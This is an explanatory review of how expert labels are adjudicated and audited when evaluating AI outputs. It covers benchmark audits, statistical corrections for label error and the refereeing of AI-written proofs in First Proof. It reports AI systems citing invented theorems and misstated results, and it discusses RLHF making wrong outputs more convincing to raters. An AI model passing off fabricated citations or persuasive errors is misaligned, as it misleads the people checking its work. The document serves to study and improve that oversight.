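In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) wanted reference labels for training automatic judges to assess AI news answers, including whether they cite good sources and treat their subjects neutrally. Experts apply a written protocol, and a senior expert settles each disputed item. The researchers also look for standards that experts repeatedly disagree about and revise them, since the wording or rating scale may be at fault.

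Some disputes remain because experts disagree fundamentally, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". They give those items to a larger group of experts with the same guidelines and take a majority vote only if that group can't agree either. On held-out test answers, agreement between two experts (alpha) was 0.72 for neutrality, and 0.83 and 0.69 for source quality.

Those figures come from experts using standards that the team had already refined for consistent use. Experts without that protocol would probably agree less. Revising a protocol during grading also creates extra work, because earlier labels may no longer fit the new wording and someone has to grade those outputs again.

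### Discussing until everyone agrees

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared a majority vote with discussion by the same experts. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to the most advanced form. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

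The consensus grade differed from the majority vote on 113 of 1,813 photographs of usable quality. Discussion raised the grade on 97 of these and lowered it on 16. Of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease by consensus, 25 (11.9%) had been graded below moderate by majority vote, including 22 graded as free of disease.

The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed about, so each of those 25 had at least one dissenter. The dissenters often won, presumably because someone who has noticed a tiny lesion can point it out to the others. Someone who notices a factual error in a language model's answer should be able to do the same. If so, raters will tend to look worse when judged against labels settled by discussion than against majority votes, and most of the extra errors counted against them will be real.

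But Krause and colleagues had no separate test to show who was right. The 11.9% measures the vote against a consensus that the same three people produced, and a confident specialist can persuade the others and still be wrong.

The specialists also changed their standards as they talked. They had disagreed about where one grade ended and the next began, and agreeing on more precise definitions resolved many of these disputes. Afterwards, all three said they had been more precise than doctors are in everyday practice. If a re-grading panel did the same, it would judge raters by a standard they had never been given.

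The researchers' software seemed to have improved more when it was judged against the consensus than against the majority vote. The area under the curve for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 for the old model to 0.986 for the new one against the consensus, a gain of 0.044, and from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority vote, a gain of 0.034.

Discussion takes a lot of expert time, but a model can benefit even when experts discuss only a small share of the images. Krause and colleagues used consensus grades for only 3,737 development photographs and ordinary grades for about 1.7 million. Using the small set to choose between versions of the model improved its performance substantially.

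### Estimating how reliable each expert is

Researchers can also give more weight to more accurate experts, even without known right answers to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the labels and the experts' error rates together. They had patient records in mind, where nobody knows the true answer for certain.

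This example applies the method to the 100 approved outputs and assumes that the three experts have the same error rates, to keep the arithmetic short. The full method estimates the error rates separately for each expert.

1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, which makes 20 outputs wrong and 80 right.
2. Estimate the experts' error rates from those labels. On the 20 wrong outputs, they made 48 of 60 possible objections, so each catches 80% of wrong outputs. On the 80 right ones, they made 20 of 240, so each objects to 8.3% of right outputs.
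3. Use these rates to work out how likely each output is to be wrong, given its number of objections, k.
4. Estimate the error rates again from these probabilities, counting an output with a 10% chance of being wrong as a tenth of a wrong output. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The formula for step 3 is:

P(wrong) = w × s^k × (1 − s)^(3−k) / [w × s^k × (1 − s)^(3−k) + (1 − w) × f^k × (1 − f)^(3−k)]

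In the first round, the share of outputs that are wrong (w) is 0.20, the share of wrong outputs that an expert catches (s) is 0.80, and the share of right outputs that an expert objects to (f) is 0.083. An output with one objection then has a 10% chance of being wrong, and one with two objections has an 83% chance.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". After many rounds, the estimates settle at 24% of outputs being wrong, with each expert catching 69% of the wrong ones and objecting to 8% of the right ones. An output's final probability of being wrong is 1% with no objections, 24% with one, 89% with two and over 99% with three.

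The estimated share of wrong outputs is higher than the 20% found by majority vote because some wrong outputs draw only one objection. But if researchers must label each output right or wrong, they get the same labels as they would by majority vote, since only outputs with two or three objections are more likely to be wrong than right.

The method's labels can differ from a majority vote when some experts are better than others. Suppose one expert catches 95% of wrong outputs and objects to 2% of right ones, while the other two each catch 60% of wrong outputs and object to 20% of right ones. If 24% of all outputs are wrong, an output that only the better expert objects to has a 79% chance of being wrong, so the method would label it wrong even though the other two passed it.

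The formula multiplies the experts' rates together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent among the wrong outputs and among the correct ones. If all three experts tend to miss the same errors, the method will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy, and the estimated share of wrong outputs will be too low.

Three experts giving right-or-wrong labels are too few to test whether their errors are independent. The full method has seven unknowns (the share of items that are wrong and two error rates per expert), and the eight possible vote patterns supply only seven independent numbers, so the model can fit the data perfectly even if the experts' errors are not independent.

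*An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) makes the related criticism that such algorithms infer the truth by measuring annotators against each other, which favours experts with conventional opinions. An expert who regularly catches errors that everyone else misses will look like one who raises false alarms, and the method will give that expert's objections less weight.

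### Keeping the spread of grades

Researchers can also skip the single label and score raters or models against all the grades. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues did this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023) for software that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Each dermatologist had ranked possible diagnoses from a list of 419 conditions.

In one case, six dermatologists looked at the same growth. Three ranked hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first, and two did the same for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Five of the six included melanoma in their rankings. Counting first choices would make hemangioma the label, while taking the most severe diagnosis would make it melanoma.

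Two models each gave three guesses for this case. Both included hemangioma, so both would be correct against that label, but only one included melanoma. Stutz and colleagues instead simulated many sets of condition probabilities consistent with the dermatologists' lists. Under one of their two statistical models, the guesses without melanoma included the most probable condition in 70% of the simulations, and the guesses with melanoma included it in all of them.

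The top diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases, and a model's measured accuracy could vary by up to 4% between simulations. The models usually scored better against a single label than in the simulations.

The results depend on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues didn't know the right value, so they tried a range. Like Dawid and Skene, they assume that experts err independently, so their method doesn't protect against mistakes that experts share.

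A single label can also make a model's stated uncertainty too low. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) studies software that gives a set of possible diagnoses meant to include the right one a chosen share of the time. When the sets were calibrated on majority-vote labels to include the right diagnosis 72% of the time, their coverage of the experts' own diagnoses fell short of that target by 10% on average.

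The simplest way to combine a re-grading panel's verdicts is to count each expert's verdict as a third of a label. The experts objected in 68 of their 300 verdicts on the approved outputs, so this method counts 23% of those outputs as wrong. It is easy to calculate and uses every verdict, but it gives a careless objection as much weight as a sound one.

### What happens when only disputed items are reopened

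Senior rulings and discussions usually cover only the items on which graders disagreed, so errors that every grader made are not corrected. Krause's three specialists, for example, did not discuss any photograph that they had all graded as healthy, so their consensus can't include disease that all three missed.

The bias is worse if researchers reopen only the items on which the experts disagree with the raters being checked. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, raters approved 120 of the 300 wrong ones, or 40%. Suppose one expert re-grades everything and mislabels 10% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. A colleague who is never wrong then reviews only the 252 outputs on which the expert and the raters disagreed.

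The colleague corrects every mistake among the 252 outputs, but 19 remain among the others. The expert and the raters both approved 12 wrong outputs and both rejected 7 right ones. Because the raters made the same 19 mistakes as the expert, the measured false approval rate is 108/295, or 37%, which is lower than the true rate even though the colleague made no errors.

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, found this bias in their own work and changed their procedure. They had written a simple classifier program to detect tool requests in a language model's output, and they checked it against human labels for 98 outputs. The first annotator disagreed with the classifier on 13. They re-examined only those 13 and changed 10 of the labels to match the classifier, which raised kappa from 0.71 to 0.94.

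Many of the reversals were probably right, since the annotator had often stopped reading before reaching the request. But the procedure could only raise agreement, so Wang and Sang did not treat the 0.94 as evidence of reliability. They had a second annotator label all 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's verdicts or the first annotator's labels. They also decided in advance that if the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree on an output, it would go to a third person, who would see nobody's labels.

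The third person disagreed with the classifier on 6 of these 15 outputs. The table shows the classifier's precision, the share of its detections that people confirmed, for each source of labels.

| Source of the labels | Detections confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, with disputes with the classifier reopened | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| Second annotator alone | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Both annotators, with every split decided by a blind third person | 36 of 40 | 90% |

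The drop is only three outputs out of 40, so the exact figures are uncertain. Nobody reopened the 83 unanimous outputs in the second procedure either. Wang and Sang don't call the final labels independent of the classifier, because its verdicts helped determine which outputs the third person saw.

One improvement is to reopen doubtful items as well as disputed ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes an audit of coding tests in which reviewers sent low-confidence cases on for further review, even when they agreed. This method finds only the mistakes that reviewers suspect they made.

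Researchers can find some of the errors that the whole panel missed by rechecking a random sample of unanimous items. Suppose a fourth expert checks 20 of the 60 outputs that the panel unanimously approved and finds nothing wrong. Even if that expert never misses an error, up to about six of the 60 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. If six were, the share that the majority got wrong would rise from 20% to 26%. The fourth expert should use a different method where possible, such as running the code or checking the sources, because someone who repeats the panel's reading may repeat its mistakes.

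### What to report

Researchers should choose the adjudication rule before they see any grades, so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they prefer. They should also report how often the experts agreed before adjudication. Agreement afterwards is weak evidence of the experts' reliability, because adjudication is meant to remove disagreement.

For the 100 approved outputs, two experts chosen at random would agree 79% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.39. The final labels alone don't show that the experts split on almost a third of the outputs.

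It also helps to show how results vary with how much the experts agree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answer is very uncertain, a real expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a bad rater on outputs the experts disputed, but more worrying on outputs where they agreed.

Studies should report their main result under more than one rule for combining expert grades. If two groups of raters rank in the same order under majority vote, unanimity, and a rule where any objection counts, the choice of rule matters little for comparing them.

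In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to release their datasets' raw annotations, which would let readers combine the grades by any rule they choose. For a re-grading panel, the file should give each expert's original grade, the final label and the reason for any change.

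## How many gold labels are wrong, and what does that do to a result?

Adjudication turns conflicting grades into one label, but that label can still be wrong. In 2025 and 2026, researchers rechecked several well-known AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) whose answers experts had already approved. They found faults in a tenth to two-fifths of the items. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some audits covered a whole benchmark and others only the items that looked suspicious.

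### What the audits found

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI rechecked the 138 problems (of 500) that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults. In about 49 of them, the tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description left out, and seven had other faults.

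The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. It means that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty. This is a case of partial verification, because OpenAI audited the problems where faults were most likely. The rate among the other 362 is probably much lower, but the audit didn't measure it. If 5% of those are faulty too, the total rises to about 20%.

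The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed. Lenient tests let wrong programs pass, so a model will usually seem to solve the problem.

The lower bound of 16% is well above an earlier estimate for the same benchmark. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) checked by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. If it also holds for problems that only one or two systems had solved, the figure rises to 10%. They concluded that the true figure was between 5% and 10%, and said they had judged strictly to get an upper limit.

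OpenAI found a higher rate of faults (59% against 35%) in a larger group of problems. Some of the difference probably arose because OpenAI had at least six reviewers per problem, and any one of them could report a fault for the second team to confirm. OpenAI may also have used a broader definition of a fault.

The audit weakens METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed this benchmark's tests. If the tests for at least 16% of problems can reject correct programs, METR's small check may have underestimated how many of the failed patches were good.

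OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but then also audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own judgment before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

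The engineers reviewed none of the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so their 34.1% is also a minimum, provided their verdicts were right. A random sample would have narrowed the uncertainty with little extra work. If they had reviewed 60 of the 445 at random and found nothing wrong, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken, which would put the total between 34% and 37%.

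The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers picked this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and agents picked it for 4.1%.

FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, with answers that a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. A full human review was to follow. Epoch released a new version on 12 June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

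Epoch changed or removed 19 of the 50 research-level problems, the hardest in the set (38%), and 128 of the other 300 (43%), which is 42% overall. The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly worded questions, so the share of wrong labels may be lower.

Humanity's Last Exam has been through several audits. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 very hard questions, each with a known answer that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

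FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using outside experts and one of its own AI tools for searching scientific papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. A contradiction in the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since papers also contradict each other. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

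Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its written solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty questions.

The researchers kept 668 questions (27%) unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. The 27% probably understates the share of questions that had correct answers, because the revised group includes questions where only the written solution changed, which doesn't affect scoring. Many of the undecided questions were in fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the team found answers hard to verify.

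The published scores allow a better estimate. After the repairs, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10.0 points over all text-only questions. Unchanged questions can't contribute to the rise, so the changed ones must make up about 26% of the text-only set (10.0/38.0). Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same figure.

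On the changed questions, models score 30 to 40 points higher against the repaired answers than against the originals. This suggests that the original answers were wrong, but the models also influenced the repairs. Their attempts helped to identify suspicious questions, and they supplied some of the proposed corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but some of the gain may still come from moving the answers towards those that models tend to give.

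Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report an audit of all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents, not only the suspicious ones. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Larson and Leach judged the labels by criteria they had to write themselves, because the collection's creators never published definitions of their 16 categories.

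The best published model matches 98.8% of the labels in this collection. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong, the model must have reproduced most of the mistakes. One possible reason is that about 35% of the test documents have a near-duplicate in the training data. After Larson and Leach corrected all the defects they found, the best model they retrained was 96.5% accurate.

### Why hard questions collect wrong labels

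Humanity's Last Exam excluded any question that leading models could already answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that about 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that the models got wrong and that went on to expert review. But a question with a wrong gold label nearly always passes this filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

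If only 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and all of these got through, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%. Each question then had one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers and reviewers picked the best ones in a second. These reviews must have removed some of the wrong answers, but a few minutes of reading may not reveal an error in a graduate-level problem.

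If researchers in a re-grading study keep only the outputs that fooled the most raters, they will also keep a large share of the outputs that the experts mislabelled. A correct output labelled "wrong" looks like an extremely persuasive error because nearly every rater approves it.

### How wrong labels change the false approval rate

Correcting the labels raised scores but mostly didn't change how the models ranked. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues list kept the same order, except that the corrected questions broke a tie. FrontierMath's rankings also stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But a re-grading panel usually has to report how often raters are fooled, and wrong labels can change that rate a lot.

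In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, and raters approve 40% of those and 90% of the right ones. Suppose the experts mislabel 10% of the wrong outputs as right and 5% of the right outputs as wrong, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the raters' verdicts.

| Truth | Expert label | Outputs | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 270 | 108 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 |
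| Right | Wrong | 35 | 31.5 |
| Right | Right | 665 | 598.5 |

The experts label 305 outputs wrong, and raters approve 139.5 of them on average. The measured false approval rate is 139.5/305, or 45.7%, but the true rate is 40%.

The distortion comes from the 35 right outputs that the experts marked wrong. Raters correctly approved 90% of these, but the study counts each approval as a mistake. The 30 errors that the experts missed don't add to the distortion. Raters approved 40% of them, the same share as for the other wrong outputs, so leaving them out only makes the sample smaller.

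In general, the measured rate is a weighted average:

measured false approval rate = (1 − q) × F + q × G

F is the true false approval rate, and G is the share of right outputs that raters approve. The weight q is the share of outputs labelled wrong that are really right:

q = (1 − w) × c / [w × (1 − m) + (1 − w) × c]

Here w is the share of all outputs that are wrong, m is the share of wrong outputs that experts miss, and c is the share of right outputs that they mark as wrong. In the example, q is 35/305, or 11.5%. Raters nearly always approve right outputs more often than wrong ones, so independent label errors raise the measured rate.

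The same errors make changes in F look smaller. Suppose RLHF makes the wrong outputs more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them instead of 40%. The raters now approve 162 of the 270 wrong outputs that the experts caught, plus the same 31.5 right ones, so the measured rate is 193.5/305, or 63.4%. The measured rate rises by only 17.7 points when the true rate rises by 20, because only a share 1 − q of any change in F shows up.

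A study with these labels would therefore overstate how often raters are fooled, so the 45.7% and the 63.4% are both too high. It would also understate how much that rate rose, and so would not exaggerate the effect of RLHF.

If experts tend to make the same mistakes as the raters, the measured error rate can fall below the true one instead. The formula doesn't cover that case.

### Why this matters most when true errors are rare

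The experts' mistakes on right outputs hardly matter when a third of the outputs are wrong, but they can dominate the result for a good model, which gets few outputs wrong. In the table, the raters and experts are the same as before, and only the share of wrong outputs changes.

| Wrong outputs | Labelled wrong but really right (q) | Measured false approval rate (truth: 40%) | A true 20-point rise measures as |
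|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 46% | 17.7 points |
| 10% | 33% | 57% | 13.3 points |
| 5% | 51% | 66% | 9.7 points |
| 2% | 73% | 77% | 5.4 points |

A developer who re-graded each new model with the same panel would see the false approval rate rise from 46% to 77% as the models improved. Although the raters were equally good throughout, better models would seem to be better at fooling people. If a model never made a mistake, the experts would still label 50 of its 1,000 outputs as wrong. Raters would have approved 45 of those 50, for a measured false approval rate of 90%.

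To keep q below 10% when 5% of outputs are wrong, a panel can mislabel only about one in 190 correct outputs as wrong. Few panels are likely to be that accurate unless they recheck every output they label wrong.

Expert mistakes also distort the share of approved outputs that are wrong, and here the errors the experts miss do matter. In the original example the true share is 16% (120/750), but the experts label 139.5 of the 750 approved outputs wrong, or 18.6%. Missing real errors lowers the figure and labeling correct outputs wrong raises it, so the two partly cancel. With a better model they barely cancel, because there are fewer real errors to miss. If 2% of approved outputs are really wrong, the same experts will report 6.7%.

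### Correcting the result

If researchers know how often their experts condemn right outputs, they can undo the distortion. The experts would label a share c of any batch wrong even if everything in it were right, so the correction subtracts that share from both counts:

F = (L_A − c × A) / (L − c × N)

Of N outputs, raters approved A. Experts labelled L outputs as wrong, including L_A that raters had approved. In the example, this gives (139.5 − 37.5)/(305 − 50) = 102/255, or 40%.

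Researchers don't need to know how often experts miss errors to correct the false approval rate, because that rate cancels out. They do need it to correct the share of approved items that are wrong. The corrected share is (18.6% − c)/(1 − m − c), or 13.6%/0.85 = 16%. Both formulas assume that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the raters' verdicts.

### Estimating how often the experts are wrong

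**Repeat grading.** A second panel can grade some of the same outputs without seeing the first panel's labels. Two panels as accurate as the one in the example would disagree on about 12% of outputs. If the panels are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, their error rate e satisfies 2e(1 − e) = 0.12, so e is about 6.4%. The actual error rate in the example is 6.5%, or 65 wrong labels in 1,000.

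That total is of limited use because it doesn't separate missed errors from correct outputs marked wrong. The measured false approval rate would still be 40% if all 65 wrong labels were missed errors, but 49% if all 65 were correct outputs marked wrong. Both panels can also make the same mistake, so low disagreement sets no upper limit on the number of wrong labels.

Seeding the outputs with known-good items, like the human-written patches in METR's study, measures c, and seeding them with known-bad items measures m. The correction for the false approval rate uses only c, so most of the seeds for that purpose should be known-good.

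Estimating c precisely takes many known-good items. If the panel grades 100 of them and condemns five, the estimate is 5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Over that range, the corrected false approval rate in the example falls from 44% to 29%. With 400 known-good items and 20 condemned, the interval narrows to between 3.1% and 7.6%, and the corrected rate lies between 36% and 42%.

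If the known-good items are unusually clear, experts will mark few of them wrong, and the estimate of c will be too low. Planted errors may be easier to spot than ones a model has learned to disguise, which would make the panel seem better at catching errors than it is.

To count as known, a seed's label needs more support than an expert's past approval, as the benchmark audits show. Some of METR's known-good patches may have been flawed. The safest seeds are ones that somebody can verify in another way, such as a calculation that a machine can check.

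In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect medical tests without a gold standard, that is, without knowing who is really ill. Their method gives both tests to everyone in two groups, one with more disease than the other. Here the raters can be one test and the expert panel the other, and the groups can be two batches of outputs.

Each batch gives four counts that add up to a known total, so only three are free to vary. Two batches therefore supply six numbers for six unknowns: the share of wrong outputs in each batch, the raters' two error rates, and the experts' two error rates. For two batches of 2,000 outputs, the average counts might look like this.

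| Raters | Experts | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Wrong | 279 | 405 |
| Reject | Wrong | 331 | 545 |
| Approve | Right | 1,221 | 895 |
| Reject | Right | 169 | 155 |

A computer search for the six values that reproduce these counts finds that 30% of the first batch and 50% of the second are wrong. It also finds that raters approve 40% of the wrong outputs and 90% of the right ones, and that experts miss 10% of the wrong outputs and mark 5% of the right ones as wrong. Swapping "right" and "wrong" gives a second solution that fits equally well, which researchers rule out by assuming that the experts are better than chance.

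The method needs three assumptions:

- The raters' and the experts' mistakes are independent among the wrong outputs, and also among the right ones.
- Raters and experts have the same error rates in both batches.
- The batches contain clearly different shares of wrong outputs. If the shares are equal, the second batch adds no information, and if they are close, small accidents of sampling can move the estimates a long way.

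The assumption of equal error rates rules out the most obvious choice of batches, outputs from before and after RLHF. If RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing, the raters' false approval rate differs between those batches, which is the difference the study is meant to measure. Researchers would need to split the outputs on something that changes how often the model is wrong without changing how visible its errors are. Topic might work, but errors on harder topics tend to be harder to see as well as more numerous.

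With only two batches, a perfect fit is no evidence for the assumptions, as with Dawid and Skene's method for three experts. A third batch gives nine numbers for seven unknowns, and the two extra numbers allow a limited check. If no single set of error rates fits all three batches, at least one assumption must be wrong. But a good fit doesn't prove independence, because raters and experts who miss the same errors in every batch can produce counts that fit perfectly. Seeded items test the experts without relying on the raters, so a study that can use both methods should compare their estimates of c.

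## Are experts fooled by AI outputs too?

The usual corrections for wrong labels fail if the same persuasive output fools both raters and experts. To show that an output fooled an expert, researchers need to know that the expert approved it and have better evidence, obtained later, that it was wrong. Most re-grading studies have only the expert's verdict. Research mathematics has some of the clearest public cases, because specialists sometimes recheck a proof and change their minds.

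### The first round of First Proof

First Proof tests whether AI systems can prove results that mathematicians have found but not yet published. For the first round, on 5 February 2026, a team of 11 mathematicians posted ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove a bigger one) from their own unreleased papers and gave anyone interested about a week to prove them. The team didn't grade the attempts, and left mathematicians to discuss them online.

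OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted the results on 14 February, the day the organisers released their own solutions. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the model had worked with feedback from expert mathematicians. OpenAI's chief scientist said the team believed six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, but other mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, lists only five such proofs. The company first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

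This is a case of knowledgeable people approving a wrong proof, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. One wrong proof in six approvals is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 64%. The company also had an interest in a high count, and it hedged its claims from the start. Its announcement doesn't name the people who checked problem 2 or give the time they spent. One OpenAI researcher singled out problems 4 and 6 as coming from fields familiar to many of the team, so the team may have known less about the field of problem 2.

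Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems, but experts disagreed about one of the proofs, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The disagreement alone doesn't show which experts were right.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not part of the team, said these errors are hard to spot because models cite a published result as stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described the typical reaction as "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" A referee can usually take a colleague's fluent use of technical terms as a sign of understanding and skim the routine parts of the paper, but fluency is a much less reliable sign of understanding in a language model's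 output.

### The second round, with 30 referees

For the second round, the organisers replaced the online discussion with formal refereeing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage.

From March to May, the organisers collected problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each needed a nonstandard idea and had a proof of at most eight pages, which one expert in the field checked. Contributors wrote down in advance how novel and difficult they thought their problem was. In late April, the organisers tested several current models on the problems with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from existing papers and kept ten that none of the models had solved.

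Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were academic "harnesses", programs that call publicly available models. Together they produced 39 proofs, one short of a full set, because a technical fault left one harness without an answer to problem 6.

The problems' authors suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, 30 in all. Two or three of them read each proof, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The proofs had random animal names, so referees could not see which system had written them. Referees could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgements.

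Each proof got one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, they called it minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below "minor revisions", however badly written. The organisers then turned the referees' recommendations into one verdict per proof.

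| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The first two ratings count as a pass, so 17 of the 39 proofs passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. On problem 5, about random processes, ProofCouncil found a new argument that all three referees rated essentially flawless. On problem 4, in geometry, no system made substantial progress. Momus's results probably understate what it can do, since its developers reported faults that corrupted the run.

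The referees disagreed only mildly. On one proof of problem 1, one referee wanted clearer wording and the other thought the proof essentially flawless. On one proof of problem 8, they debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. That proof relied on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature but that appears nowhere in it. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time working out how someone might prove it. The organisers' summaries describe no proof that one referee passed and another failed. The referees may have agreed partly because they spent two days talking in the same building.

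The referees also caught errors that most readers would have missed. ChatGPT's proof of problem 4 attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove. All three referees noticed. ChatGPT's proof of problem 5 was presented as complete, but it said that a published result holds everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The organisers thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating that error, and all three referees rejected the proof.

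These referees had advantages that an ordinary panel lacks. They compared the AI proofs with the human ones, so they knew the right answers. Two of Momus's proofs argued for the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. One referee on problem 2 complained that the AI proofs had borrowed from a paper without citing it, and the comment makes clear that the referee wrote that paper.

The round had no higher standard for checking the 17 proofs that passed. If referees miss the fatal flaw in one out of ten bad proofs, the 22 that failed would be nine-tenths of the bad ones, and two or three of the 17 would be wrong. The results are equally consistent with all 17 being correct.

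### What one referee catches and another misses

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), including Abouzaid, turned the referee reports into a test for automatic proof checkers. They dropped one system, presumably Momus, whose proofs had many errors each. From the rest, they kept only proofs that the referees had unanimously rated essentially flawless or unanimously judged to need major revisions. That left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. GPT-5.5 then merged the referees' comments into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with the faulty passage, an explanation, and the names of the referees who had raised it.

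Records like these make it possible to estimate how many errors each referee misses. Suppose one referee lists ten errors, another lists eight, and six appear on both lists. The first referee caught six of the second's eight, or 75%, and the second caught six of the first's ten, or 60%. If they worked independently, the proofs contain about 10 × 8/6, or 13 errors, and together they found 12. The real total is probably higher, because referees tend to catch the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

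For First Proof, even an exact count of errors that only one referee raised would overstate how many the others missed. The referees had to rate each proof, and someone who has found a fatal gap on page two has little reason to list a smaller one on page six. Keeping only proofs with unanimous ratings biases the count in the other direction, because it removes proofs where one referee noticed something that changed the verdict and another didn't.

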